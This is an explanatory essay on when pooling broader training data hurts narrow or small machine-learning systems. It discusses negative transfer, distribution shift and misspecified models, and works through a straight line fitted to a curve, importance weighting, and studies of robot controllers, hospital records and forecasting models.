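# Whether Broader Training Data Can Harm Specialised Learning Systems

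## What specialised systems are and what it means to broaden their training data

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) trained a robot controller with 35 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on data pooled from nine kinds of robot arm. On one robot's familiar tasks, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for the same network trained only on that robot's data. A controller with 55 billion parameters, trained on the same pool plus images and text from the web, reached 91%.

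Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, and engineers often improve them by collecting more varied ones. This has worked so well for large language and image models that it is now close to a default. But many systems are deliberately small, narrow or rigid because engineers designed them for one job, such as calculating a hospital's risk score or controlling a single factory arm. Training such a system on broader data can make it worse at that job.

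### Training and the ways to specialise

A learning system starts out as a family of functions. Each function turns an input (a camera image, a patient's blood values) into an output (an arm movement, a probability of death), and the parameters pick one function out of the family. Training is the picking. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the standard account for medical prediction. There are $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$, and a loss $L$ that scores how far a prediction falls from the answer, for instance the squared difference. Training looks for the function $f$ in the family with the smallest average loss:

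$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The formula averages over whatever examples the engineers supplied and includes no term for the job the system will do later. The method relies on later cases coming from the same population as those examples.

Now suppose the engineers pool several *sources*, where a source is a dataset, task or domain that they add in the hope of helping. If source $k$ supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the examples, and $\hat R_k(f)$ is the average loss on that source, the total is a weighted sum:

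$$\hat R(f)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat R_k(f)$$

The sources and their shares together make up the *mixture*. If the family contains a function that does well on every source, pooling need not worsen performance on any of them. Otherwise, training produces a compromise, and the shares determine which sources have the larger errors.

A *specialised system* is a learner whose designer chose its size, input features, model form or division into parts to suit a narrow range of inputs. There are three main ways these choices shrink or shape the family of functions the system can learn.

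The simplest way is to use few parameters. *Capacity* is how much a model can store or represent, and it depends roughly on the number of parameters; the large robot controller has about 1,600 times as many as the small one. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of limited capacity in a deliberately simple case, a network that has room for only $N$ internal features and must serve several tasks. The best such network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the feature's weight in solving it. It drops the rest, so a small model tends to lose rare tasks, as well as complex ones that need many features of modest weight. Yet the small models in the paper could handle each of its tasks on its own. Training proceeds by small updates, and when tasks share parameters, updates for a common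 task can undo what the model has just learned about a rare one, an effect called *interference*.

Another way to specialise is to restrict the form of the model or its inputs. A straight line cannot follow a curve, however many points it is fitted to. Such a model is *misspecified*, meaning that no values of its parameters can express the true relation. Dockès and colleagues note that a misspecified model may fit well only in some regions of its input range. People still choose restricted forms, often for good reasons, such as letting doctors and auditors read a simple formula. Restricting the inputs also limits the relations a model can express. A risk score that uses only age and blood pressure gives two patients the same number whenever both values match, however else the patients differ.

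Designers can also divide a system into parts with fixed jobs. In a self-driving car, one part might find the edges of the road, another might track nearby vehicles, and a third might steer using their outputs. Each part has its own family of functions. The designers also decide what information passes between the parts and which part handles a given input (the *routing*). If the steering part receives only the positions of road edges and vehicles, training images of ice on the road cannot improve its steering on ice.

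A *general learner*, by contrast, is flexible and large enough to represent many different input-output relations at once. The two terms mark the ends of a scale, and both describe a system's design rather than its training history. A huge network trained only on kidney scans is still a general learner, and its owners can broaden its training data without exceeding what the design can represent.

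### Distribution shift

The *target* is the task or range of inputs the system is evaluated on. Broadening the training data means adding examples that differ from the target's, so it matters how they differ. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a system trains on and the data it meets in use. Statisticians sort these shifts by what changes, and differences between an added source and the target can be sorted the same way. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an everyday example of each kind.

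In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might then be used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labelled a cat, so a single function could in principle classify both kinds of image correctly. If training on photographs and cartoons together makes the classifier worse at photographs, the first explanations to check are that the model family is too small to include such a function and that the training procedure fails to find it.

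*Label shift* is a change in how often each answer occurs. The textbook's example is diagnosis, where a disease becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. This also changes the best prediction. Suppose every patient has either flu or a cold, and 80% of those with flu cough, compared with 20% of those with a cold. If the two illnesses are equally common, a coughing patient has an 80% chance of having flu; if only one patient in ten has flu, the chance is 31%. Such differences in frequency are common. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, compared intensive-care records from twelve American hospitals and found a death rate of 1.9% at one and about 5 to 10% at the others. Label shift is fairly easy to correct because, as Dockès and colleagues point out, anyone who knows the new frequencies can adjust the predicted probabilities by Bayes' rule without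 training a new model.

*Concept shift*, where the right answer changes for the same input, is harder. For example, Americans call soft drinks by different names in different regions, so the right word in a translation depends on where the reader lives. A system that receives only the sentence cannot satisfy every region, however many parameters it has. Adding the reader's location as an input helps, because the same sentence paired with two different locations is no longer the same input. Whether a source contradicts the target therefore depends partly on which inputs the designers give the system.

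### Negative transfer

The idea that data from one task can damage performance on another is an old one. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits the discovery to experiments by Rosenstein and colleagues, who concluded that transfer may hinder performance when the tasks are too dissimilar. What the term lacked was an agreed baseline. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied one. Write $A$ for a learning algorithm, $S$ for the source data, $T$ for the target data and $R_T$ for the expected error on the target. *Negative transfer* occurs when

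$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big) > R_T\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

and the gap between the two sides measures how bad it is. The same algorithm stands on both sides, with the added source and without it. Wang and colleagues insist on this because a comparison with the best rival method would mix the effect of the data with the effect of the method.

By this standard, the small robot controller is a clear case of harm, because the same network scored 73% with the other robots' data and 92% without it. The large controller's 91% doesn't show whether the added data helped or harmed it, because the 92% comes from a different network. That requires a comparison with the large controller trained without the other robots' data. O'Neill and colleagues ran that comparison on a separate test of unfamiliar objects and settings, and the two versions scored nearly the same.

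The baseline also depends on the amount of target data. Wang and colleagues observe that with no labelled target examples, the baseline is little better than guessing, and almost any source will beat it. When labelled examples are plentiful, even a slightly different source can do harm. The same source might therefore help a clinic with fifty patients on file and hurt a hospital with fifty thousand, and both results would be correct. But more target data also helps prevent harm, because it lets an algorithm work out which parts of the source resemble the target and which to discard. Negative transfer therefore depends on the source, the target, the algorithm and the amount of target data, so it makes little sense to call a dataset harmful in itself.

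### Four questions that often run together

The claim that broad data "hurt" a model can mean different things, depending partly on where performance was measured. A model can get worse on its original range but better on average over a wider one. The small robot controller that got worse in the example above did better, averaged over five small datasets, than the same network trained on each dataset alone. An average over the target itself can also hide losses. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three most similar hospitals to one hospital's training set, a simple model's overall score rose from 0.842 to 0.855. (The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.) But its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup of patients where it does worst, fell from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues attribute this to small samples, and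 they are probably right, because each hospital's test set held only 400 patients.

It also matters whether new data are added to the old data or replace some of them. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further) on eight types of question and exercise, such as definitions and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Every run had exactly 6,000 examples, split equally among the types, so a mixture of two types had 3,000 of each and a mixture of six had 1,000. If accuracy falls when a type is added, the cause may therefore be the new examples or the loss of old ones. Their main measure also differs from Wang and colleagues' baseline, because it records the effect of replacing an average source with a particular one. Shen and colleagues took 1,500 patients from each hospital, so adding a second hospital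 doubled the training set without removing any patients. Even then, by the weighted sum above, the original hospital's share of the average loss drops from all of it to half. Lost examples therefore can't explain any harm when data are only added, though a worse compromise between the sources still could.

It also matters whether a system encounters the broader data during training or only afterwards. If a cat classifier trained only on photographs fails on cartoons, its training was too narrow, and the failure is if anything a reason to add cartoons. If a classifier trained on both gets worse at photographs, that is evidence that broader data can do harm. Dockès and colleagues fit a linear classifier to simulated patients and find that it does poorly on an older group, while a more flexible classifier performs adequately. Adding more of the older patients to the training set might well have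 reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on the young, but testing that would take a separate experiment. The researchers advise collecting diverse data and using powerful models, which is sensible but leaves open what a team should do when it has diverse data and cannot use a powerful model.

Finally, more data can cause harm even when it is no broader. In *double descent*, test error falls, rises to a peak, and falls again as training examples are added. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that this can happen in a linear model with 1,000 input dimensions, with the peak where there are as many examples as dimensions, even though every example comes from the same population. Overtraining can also cause harm. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model with a billion parameters scored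 over 2% worse on several benchmarks when its initial training used 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) rather than 2.3 trillion, with the same further training on following instructions in both cases. Double descent is rare in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is not expected when engineers stop training early, and it generally does not appear as language models scale up.

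### Three views

Some hold that breadth helps, because many sources together cover variations that any single dataset misses, and a general model that learns from all of them often beats a narrow one even at the narrow one's own task. Others hold that breadth harms systems not designed for it. A model with few parameters, a restricted form or fixed components can fit one part of a wide range of data only by fitting another part less well, and that other part may be the task it was built for. A third view is that the outcome depends on which data the engineers add, because each source has its own effect on each target. Two sources can even have opposite effects on each other's tasks. Siboni and Rostami found pairs of exercise types, all generated from one set of neuroscience papers, in which training on the first improved results on the second, but training on the second worsened results on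 the first.

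## The case that varied data improves learners

People who favour broad training data usually claim that a learner trained on many sources should match a specialist at the specialist's own task and do far better at everything else. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory on a trillion-parameter language and image model for science, goes further. It reports that a large enough generalist, trained jointly on general and scientific tasks, can outperform specialised models on several scientific tasks, contrary to what it calls the common belief in specialists.

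Supporters of varied data argue that a specialised system usually has too little evidence to learn from. One hospital's records are a small, skewed sample of how patients behave, and an engineer who rejects other hospitals' records is discarding information. The claim is about general learners, so if a small system gets worse on broader data, a supporter can reply that the system is too small and should be replaced.

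Three mechanisms could produce the gain, and each one needs something different from the data.

### Sources that share structure

Suppose a clinic wants to know the average blood pressure of its patients. It has $n$ records of its own and could add $m$ records from other clinics, where the true average differs by $\delta$. If individual readings vary around the average with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the pooled average is

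$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}+\left(\frac{m\,\delta}{n+m}\right)^2$$

The left-hand term is chance error, which shrinks with every added record. The right-hand term is bias from differences between the clinics. With 50 records and a standard deviation of 10 points, the clinic's typical error on its own data is about 1.4 points. Adding 450 records from clinics whose average is 1 point higher reduces the error to about 1.0, so the extra data help despite the bias. A clinic with 5,000 records of its own has a typical error of only 0.14, and adding 45,000 records from the same outside clinics raises it to 0.9.

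This calculation applies one answer to all the clinics. A general learner that receives the clinic's identity as an input can do better, because it can use all the clinics' records to learn what they have in common, such as how blood pressure rises with age, and the local records to learn how each clinic differs. Supporters of broad data have this kind of learner in mind, because it can reduce the chance error without taking on all of the bias.

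Combining sources can also cancel out their individual mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this in an invented world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into short paragraphs and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on them. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Every expert who knows a fact gives the same answer, while the mistaken experts give many different ones, so the true answer tends to be the most common in the pooled text. This works only if the model gives its most likely answer. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that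 of a single expert.

The errors also have to be independent. Abreu and colleagues made them independent by design, but acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. If most sources repeat the same mistake, adding more such sources only makes the mistake more common in the training text.

### When a rule is cheaper than a list

A learner can fit its training examples by storing each one or by finding the rule that generates them. Variety favours finding the rule, because a rule stays the same size as the number of cases grows, unlike a list of stored examples.

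Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, showed that training on more varied problems can help transformers, the type of network behind current language models, solve new ones. Each training problem was a linear regression with its own hidden weights. The network saw a series of input and output pairs from one problem and predicted the next output. The researchers varied how many different problems the training set contained. With few problems, the network treated every problem as one of those it had trained on, choosing whichever best fitted the pairs, and it failed on new ones. Above a threshold number of problems, its predictions on new ones came close to those of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that doesn't require earlier training on the problem.

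Abreu and colleagues give an argument for why such a switch might happen, using questions that combine two facts. An example would be "What is the capital of the country where Mira was born?" A learner could store the answer to every combined question in a table. It could also store only the single facts and look up two of them in turn. Suppose complexity is the number of table entries, the training set has $|D|$ different combined questions, and there are $|F|$ single facts. Storing every answer costs at least $|D|$ entries. Combining facts costs at most $|F|$ entries plus a fixed overhead $\kappa$ for chaining the two look-ups. The rule is therefore the simpler solution once

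$$|D| > |F| + \kappa$$

More varied training questions increase the left-hand side, which can rise quickly because combinations multiply. If three facts lead to a country and four lead on from it, those seven facts give twelve combined questions. A learner biased towards the simplest solution that fits its data will then start combining facts, and can answer questions whose two halves come from different sources. Abreu and colleagues assume this bias, and the argument depends on it.

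Their experiment supports the argument only in part. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 combined questions. Each training question used two facts that the same expert knew. The test questions used facts from different experts, so no single expert could have answered them. Since 80,000 is well above 54,500, the inequality favours combining facts unless the overhead is very large. Yet the model answered only 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for a guessing shortcut. Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of training questions, without the threshold seen in the regression experiments.

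The kind of variety also mattered. Rewording the single-fact paragraphs in several styles raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, but rewording the combined questions had no effect. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate answer before the final one. Abreu and colleagues note that this makes it an easier kind of task, because each step is now a question that some expert could answer. In this experiment, more variety brought the model closer to the rule, but the model did not fully learn it.

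### Coverage of unfamiliar inputs

Varied data can also help because models tend to do badly on inputs unlike anything in their training data, and adding sources leaves fewer such inputs. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) trained very small transformers on English, French and German text. The models' prediction error was higher on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, which is written in an undeciphered script.

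In a further experiment, Dalla Riva trained models on source code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and varied the fraction of the code that kept its brackets. The score measured how much better the model predicted correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training, the score was −0.002, so the model did not distinguish between the two. When a tenth of the code had brackets, the score was 0.46, more than half of the 0.78 reached when all of it did.

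This is a good argument for collecting widely when nobody knows what the system will encounter in use, because broad data is more likely to include a little of what it needs. But the added code was the same kind of code as in the test. The experiment shows that filling a relevant gap helps, and a source that fills no such gap may not help in this way.

Coverage can also come from many narrow sources that each know a different part of the subject. In another of the simulations by Abreu and colleagues, each expert had just 1% of the facts right, with its accuracy varying by topic. The trained model still came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ be the quality of expert $a$'s answer to question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ the probability that a piece of text about $x$ comes from $a$. A model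 that imitates the pooled text can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_a(x)-r_b(x)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\Big]>0$$

For pooled text to produce good answers, experts who know more about a question must, on average, also write more about it. If doctors wrote mostly about law and lawyers mostly about medicine, a learner trained on their pooled text would cover both subjects but answer poorly on each. So even in a favourable setting, the result depends on how much each source contributes on each topic.

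### The same budget spread over one to twenty sources

Abreu and colleagues compare a model with the experts who wrote its training text. Wu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, make a comparison much closer to Wang and colleagues' baseline, which compares the same learner with and without the added sources.

Their model, UNICON, is a forecasting network with 41.6 million parameters. It represents each system as a graph whose nodes might be road sensors, river catchments or web pages, each with measurements over time. To make a forecast, it receives a few worked examples from the same system, each pairing a stretch of history with what came next, and then the recent history it has to continue. Its parameters stay fixed during use, so anything it learns about a new system must come from the examples.

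To measure the effect of variety, Wu and colleagues trained networks of the same design and size on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 sources, using the same total amount of computation for each network. The 20 sources covered rivers, traffic, power grids, weather, land, oceans, soil, sunlight and city travel. Training sampled them equally often, so each source in the 20-source run received about one-twentieth of the computation. The researchers compared the 20-source network with two specialists, one trained only on a Californian traffic dataset and the other only on American river catchments. They tested all the networks on periods that the training data did not include.

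| Training run | Computation spent on the specialist's source | Result on that source |
|---|---|---|
| One source, full budget | All of it | Strong |
| One source, one-twentieth of the budget | One-twentieth of a full run | Substantially worse |
| Twenty sources, full budget | About one-twentieth of a full run | Close to the full-budget specialist |

The full-budget specialists did poorly on other systems, while the 20-source network had the best overall results across the evaluation.

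The last two rows of the table are the best evidence here for shared structure. The two networks used about the same amount of computation on traffic data, but the one also trained on oceans, soil and subway journeys was much better at forecasting traffic. This shows that the network learned something from the other sources that it could apply to roads. The comparison is an odd basis for practical advice, because anyone with enough computation for the 20-source run also has enough to train the full specialist.

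The comparison with the full-budget specialist supports a more modest claim, that breadth brought large gains elsewhere without improving performance on the original task. With total computation held equal, the 20-source network came close to the specialist on the specialist's own data, a result Wu and colleagues describe as "little loss". The experiment gives an engineer no reason to add river data if they need to forecast only one road network and have the computing budget to train on it.

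The one-twentieth comparison also has a weakness. Wu and colleagues estimated how a specialist would perform on the smaller budget by interpolating between saved versions of the network from the full run, rather than training a separate specialist. Engineers often shrink the updates towards the end of training, which tends to improve the final result. A run planned for one-twentieth of the budget might therefore have done better than the full run had at that point, and the benefit from the other sources would then look smaller. The researchers also caution that they tested particular collections of sources, so the results do not give a general law for how performance depends on the amount of data, model size and computation.

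Wu and colleagues tested the 20-source network, UNICON, on nine systems outside its training data. Three came from disciplines missing from training: air quality, views of Wikipedia pages about mathematics, and disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. On all nine, UNICON beat a simpler method that averaged the outcomes of the same five examples, and it generally approached the performance of the specialists built for each system. It matched the specialist on Wikipedia views. These scores are averages, though, and they hid differences on rivers in central Europe. The specialist was more accurate at high flows and for forecasts one day ahead, so a flood-warning service might well prefer it. UNICON was more accurate at low flows and over intermediate periods.

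UNICON is also surprisingly small, with only slightly more parameters than the robot controller that got worse on pooled data in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the results suggest that model size can't be the whole explanation.

The worked examples probably account for part of the difference. If UNICON can learn to infer how a river or road behaves from the examples, it doesn't have to store the behaviour of every one, and that skill is useful for all of its sources. When Wu and colleagues paired histories with the wrong outcomes, or replaced the numbers with noise, forecasts got worse on all five systems they checked. In the three new disciplines, a single relevant example gave most of the improvement that five did. When sources contradict each other, the examples can also indicate which one applies. A specialised system with a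 fixed set of inputs often can't take in such examples.

### A larger model with reworded data

*Intern-S1-Pro* makes a stronger claim. It reports that its generalist model beats specialist models on some of the specialists' own tasks, even with similar training data. The paper credits the combination of a larger model and joint training, but the comparison changes both at once. It therefore cannot separate their effects, and a specialist of the same size might have done just as well.

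The team also reworked the training text. It turned scientific database records, which are often stored as tables, lists and matrices, into grammatical prose, and replaced abstract numerical outputs with descriptions of what they mean. It also wrote dozens of different instructions for the same scientific concept to keep the model from overfitting to repetitive data. Any of these changes could help a model trained on science alone. To isolate the effect of breadth, one would need to train the same trillion-parameter model on only the reworded scientific data and compare it on the scientific tasks with the version trained on both scientific and general data.

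The team reworded the data because it expected that mixing scientific and general text directly could cause negative transfer, and it tried to make the two kinds of text more alike before combining them. It also argues that a model covering many sciences has to be large, citing earlier translation work in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times the size of one for a single pair. So these supporters of broad training attach two conditions to it, a large model and careful preparation of the sources. Their results are good evidence that broad training can work under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that adding the same data to an existing small specialist would improve it.

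### A theorem about generalists

Dalla Riva gives the double claim a mathematical form. A language model predicts the next word in a world that can be in any of several states. The model's *encoding* groups these states, and states in the same group lead to the same predictions. For any encoding, the lowest achievable prediction loss is a floor plus an *excess loss*. The floor is set by how unpredictable the text is even when the state is known. The excess comes from grouping states that should lead to different predictions, and it is zero exactly when the states in each group should lead to the same predictions in the contexts the task includes.

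Now take $T$ tasks and mix them in equal shares. Write $\Delta_t(p)$ for the excess loss of encoding $p$ on task $t$. If the encoding stays the same across the tasks, its excess loss on the mixture is the average

$$\Delta_{\text{mix}}(p)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t(p)$$

Excess loss is never negative, so its average across tasks can be zero only if it is zero on every task. A generalist with no excess loss on the mixture therefore matches the best possible specialist on each task. The theorem also shows that if a specialist merges two states that must be told apart for another task, it has positive excess loss on that task. The generalist will then beat it in any use that includes such cases.

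The proof is short because it assumes that the generalist already makes every distinction that any of the tasks needs. A limited system may be unable to do this.

Suppose a road is equally likely to be dry, wet or icy, and a model can sort these states into only two groups. A specialist that predicts whether the road is dry can group wet with icy and always be right. A specialist that predicts whether the road is icy can group dry with wet and also always be right. A generalist needs three groups to do both tasks this well. If it has only two and groups wet with icy, it has to give even odds on the ice question whenever the road is not dry, which is two-thirds of the time. Even odds between two answers produce one bit of loss, so its excess loss on the ice question averages two-thirds of a bit, while the ice specialist's is zero. No other choice of two groups lets the generalist match both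 specialists.

Dalla Riva also proves the general version of this. If every model of a given design merges at least one pair of states that the mixture needs to keep apart, none of them can reach zero excess loss, and the theorem about generalists doesn't apply to that design. Even a design with enough capacity may fall short in practice, because the theorem concerns the best loss an encoding allows, and real training may fail to find that encoding or make full use of it.

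Adding a source can make the premise harder to meet. As Dalla Riva shows, new tasks can require a model to separate states it could previously merge, but they cannot remove a distinction the old tasks required. A general learner with spare capacity can add the new distinctions. The two-group road model has no capacity left once it answers the dryness question perfectly, so any change that improves its answers about ice will worsen its answers about dryness.

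## The case that narrow designs are harmed by a wider input range

A model with only two groups cannot get both road questions right, however much data it has. Statisticians made a more general version of this argument before large neural networks existed. Their version assumes covariate shift, meaning that the sources contain different mixes of inputs but never contradict one another about the answers. This assumption favours pooling, but pooling can still do harm if the model cannot express the true relation between inputs and answers.

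### One best fit or many

Write $f^*(x)$ for the average right answer at input $x$, so that each recorded answer $Y$ is $f^*(x)$ plus noise that averages zero. A model $g_\beta$ has parameters $\beta$, and the training inputs follow a distribution $p$. With unlimited data, least-squares training arrives at

$$\beta_p=\arg\min_\beta \mathbb{E}_p\big[(Y-g_\beta(X))^2\big]=\arg\min_\beta \mathbb{E}_p\big[(f^*(X)-g_\beta(X))^2\big]$$

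The two expressions have the same solution because the noise adds the same amount to the error whatever the parameters are. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, define this best fit separately for the training and target distributions, and ask when the two fits agree.

They agree if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some parameters $\beta^*$ make $g_{\beta^*}$ equal to $f^*$ everywhere. The error on the right-hand side is then zero for any $p$, so $\beta^*$ remains the best choice however wide the input range is. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the same argument for models that predict probabilities. At each input, the true parameters have the lowest expected loss, so they also have the lowest average loss over any collection of inputs.

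If the model is misspecified, no parameters bring the error to zero everywhere. The best fit is then a compromise, and $p$ determines which inputs count most in it. For a straight line, the compromise has an explicit formula:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(X,f^*(X))}{\mathrm{Var}_p(X)},\qquad \text{intercept}=\mathbb{E}_p[f^*(X)]-\text{slope}\times\mathbb{E}_p[X]$$

Every term depends on $p$, so a change in the input range usually moves the line.

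### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is $f^*(x)=x^2$, the model is a straight line, and the job only involves inputs between 0 and 1. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to $L$, their mean is $L/2$ and their variance is $L^2/12$. The mean of $x^2$ is $L^2/3$, and the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ is $L^3/4-L^3/6=L^3/12$. The slope is therefore $L$ and the intercept is $L^2/3-L^2/2=-L^2/6$, which gives the line

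$$g(x)=Lx-\frac{L^2}{6}$$

Training on inputs from 0 to 1 produces the line $x-\tfrac16$. Its mean squared error on that range is

$$\int_0^1\Big(x^2-x+\tfrac16\Big)^2dx=\tfrac15-\tfrac12+\tfrac49-\tfrac16+\tfrac1{36}=\tfrac1{180}\approx0.0056$$

Training on inputs from 0 to 3 produces the line $3x-\tfrac32$. Its error on the original range, 0 to 1, is

$$\int_0^1\Big(x^2-3x+\tfrac32\Big)^2dx=\tfrac15-\tfrac32+4-\tfrac92+\tfrac94=0.45$$

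The wide line's error is 81 times that of the narrow line. At an input of 0, where the right answer is 0, the narrow line gives −0.17 and the wide line gives −1.5. The added data were correct and unlimited, so the harm comes entirely from fitting a straight line to more of a curve.

A quadratic model, $a+bx+cx^2$, loses nothing. Its best parameters are $a=0$, $b=0$ and $c=1$ on both ranges, and its error is zero on both.

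Over the whole range from 0 to 3, the wide line is instead the more accurate one, with a mean squared error of 0.45 compared with 6.23 for the narrow line. Someone who wanted one line for the whole range would be right to train on all of it. The argument against breadth applies only to a system that still has to do its original task.

### When the data are noisy

Because real training sets are finite and noisy, the extra data may help. Suppose the noise has a variance of 100, so a typical recorded answer is off by 10, more than the full height of the curve between 0 and 3. One team trains its line on $n$ points between 0 and 1. Another trains on $3n$ points between 0 and 3, about $n$ of which fall in the target range, so it has about as much target data as the first team and more data overall.

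A line fitted to $N$ noisy points differs by chance from the best line for their range. At an input $x_0$, the expected squared difference is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1+\frac{(x_0-m)^2}{v}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the training inputs. The 1 in the bracket comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The second term comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further $x_0$ is from the centre of the data.

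For the narrow team, $m=\tfrac12$ and $v=\tfrac1{12}$. The average squared distance of target inputs from the centre is also $\tfrac1{12}$, so the bracket averages 2 and the estimation error is $200/n$. For the wide team, $m=\tfrac32$ and $v=\tfrac34$, and the average squared distance is $\tfrac{13}{12}$. The bracket averages $1+\tfrac{13}{9}=\tfrac{22}{9}$, so with $3n$ points the estimation error is about $81/n$. The wide data are centred away from the target inputs, but there are three times as many points and they give a more precise estimate of the slope.

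The total error on the target is the misfit of the best line plus the estimation error. For a quadratic, the misfit is zero and the estimation error is $300/n$ from narrow data and about $115/n$ from wide data.

| Model and training data | Error on 0 to 1 | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, $n$ narrow points | $0.0056+200/n$ | 2.01 | 0.21 |
| Line, $3n$ wide points | $0.45+81/n$ | 1.26 | 0.53 |
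| Quadratic, $n$ narrow points | $300/n$ | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic, $3n$ wide points | $115/n$ | 1.15 | 0.11 |

The wider data reduce the line's error by more than a third when there are 100 narrow points, but more than double it when there are 1,000. The two lines have equal error at $n\approx267$ narrow points, where the wide data's reduction in estimation error, about $118.5/n$, equals their extra misfit of 0.444. The team should add the wider data only if it has fewer narrow points than that. The clinic that pooled blood-pressure records faced the same trade-off.

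The quadratic gains from the wider data at every sample size, but with only narrow data the line is the better choice until $n$ reaches 18,000, because it has one fewer parameter to estimate and almost no misfit on a short stretch of the curve. A sensible designer would therefore choose the line for 1,000 narrow points and the quadratic for 3,000 wide ones. Keeping the line after adding the wide data combines a design suited to one range with data from another, which is what usually happens when a team broadens the training data of an existing specialised system. Splitting the range among several lines would be an alternative to switching to the quadratic.

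### Weighting the data towards the target

A team that cannot change its model can change how much each example counts. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed which weights to use. If $p(x)$ is the density of training inputs and $q(x)$ the density of target inputs, each example gets the weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. For any loss $\ell$,

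$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)\big]=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell(X,Y)\big]$$

so the weighted average loss on the training data estimates the loss on the target. This is *importance weighting*. It requires the training data to include every kind of input that the target does. As Dockès and colleagues point out, no weights can turn a dataset of men into a sample of the general population.

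In the straight-line example, exact weighting gives points between 0 and 1 a weight of 3 and all others a weight of zero. This removes the harm of the wider data by discarding it, so the fit returns to the narrow line, with its misfit of 0.0056. But the estimation error also returns to $200/n$, because only $n$ of the $3n$ points still count.

It costs more when the target consists largely of cases that are rare in training. Suppose 1,000 patients include only 10 of a type that makes up half of the target population. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 990 a weight of about 0.5. A standard measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size,

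$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which here is about 40. A few unusual patients among the 10 could move the whole model.

Shimodaira proved that, for large samples, the density ratio is the optimal weight when the model is misspecified, and equal weights are optimal when it is correct. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between the two, as the line fitted to the curve illustrates. At $n=267$, the narrow and wide lines both have a total error of about 0.755. If each point outside the target range counts as a tenth of a point, the best line becomes roughly $2.57x-0.93$. Its misfit on the target is 0.21 and its estimation error is about $98/n$, so its total error is 0.58, which is lower than when the outside points are fully counted or left out.

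*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) offers a way to find such a compromise without knowing the truth. The method raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A patient's weight of 50 stays at 50 when $\lambda=1$, falls to about 7 when $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and becomes 1, the same as everyone else's, when $\lambda=0$. This would not produce the tenths above, because zero stays zero at any positive power, but it helps when the two populations overlap. Earlier methods selected a single power. This one fits the model at many powers and averages the results, choosing each fit's share by a criterion that measures how far the average is from the fully weighted fit, which is roughly unbiased but unstable, and adds a penalty for variance.

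They prove that if the linear model is misspecified, the error of this average approaches that of the best possible average of the same candidates as the sample grows. If the model is correct, the shares concentrate near the unweighted fit, but this requires a penalty that grows with the sample, and the fixed value that makes the criterion unbiased is not enough. Both results assume that the weights have an upper limit. Because all the candidates are linear, the method can find a good line for the target but cannot reduce the error below that of the best line.

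The method is designed for teams with no labelled examples from the target. A team that is broadening the data of a working system usually has some in its original data. It can hold back a portion of them, try several weights for the new data and keep the one that does best on the held-back examples.

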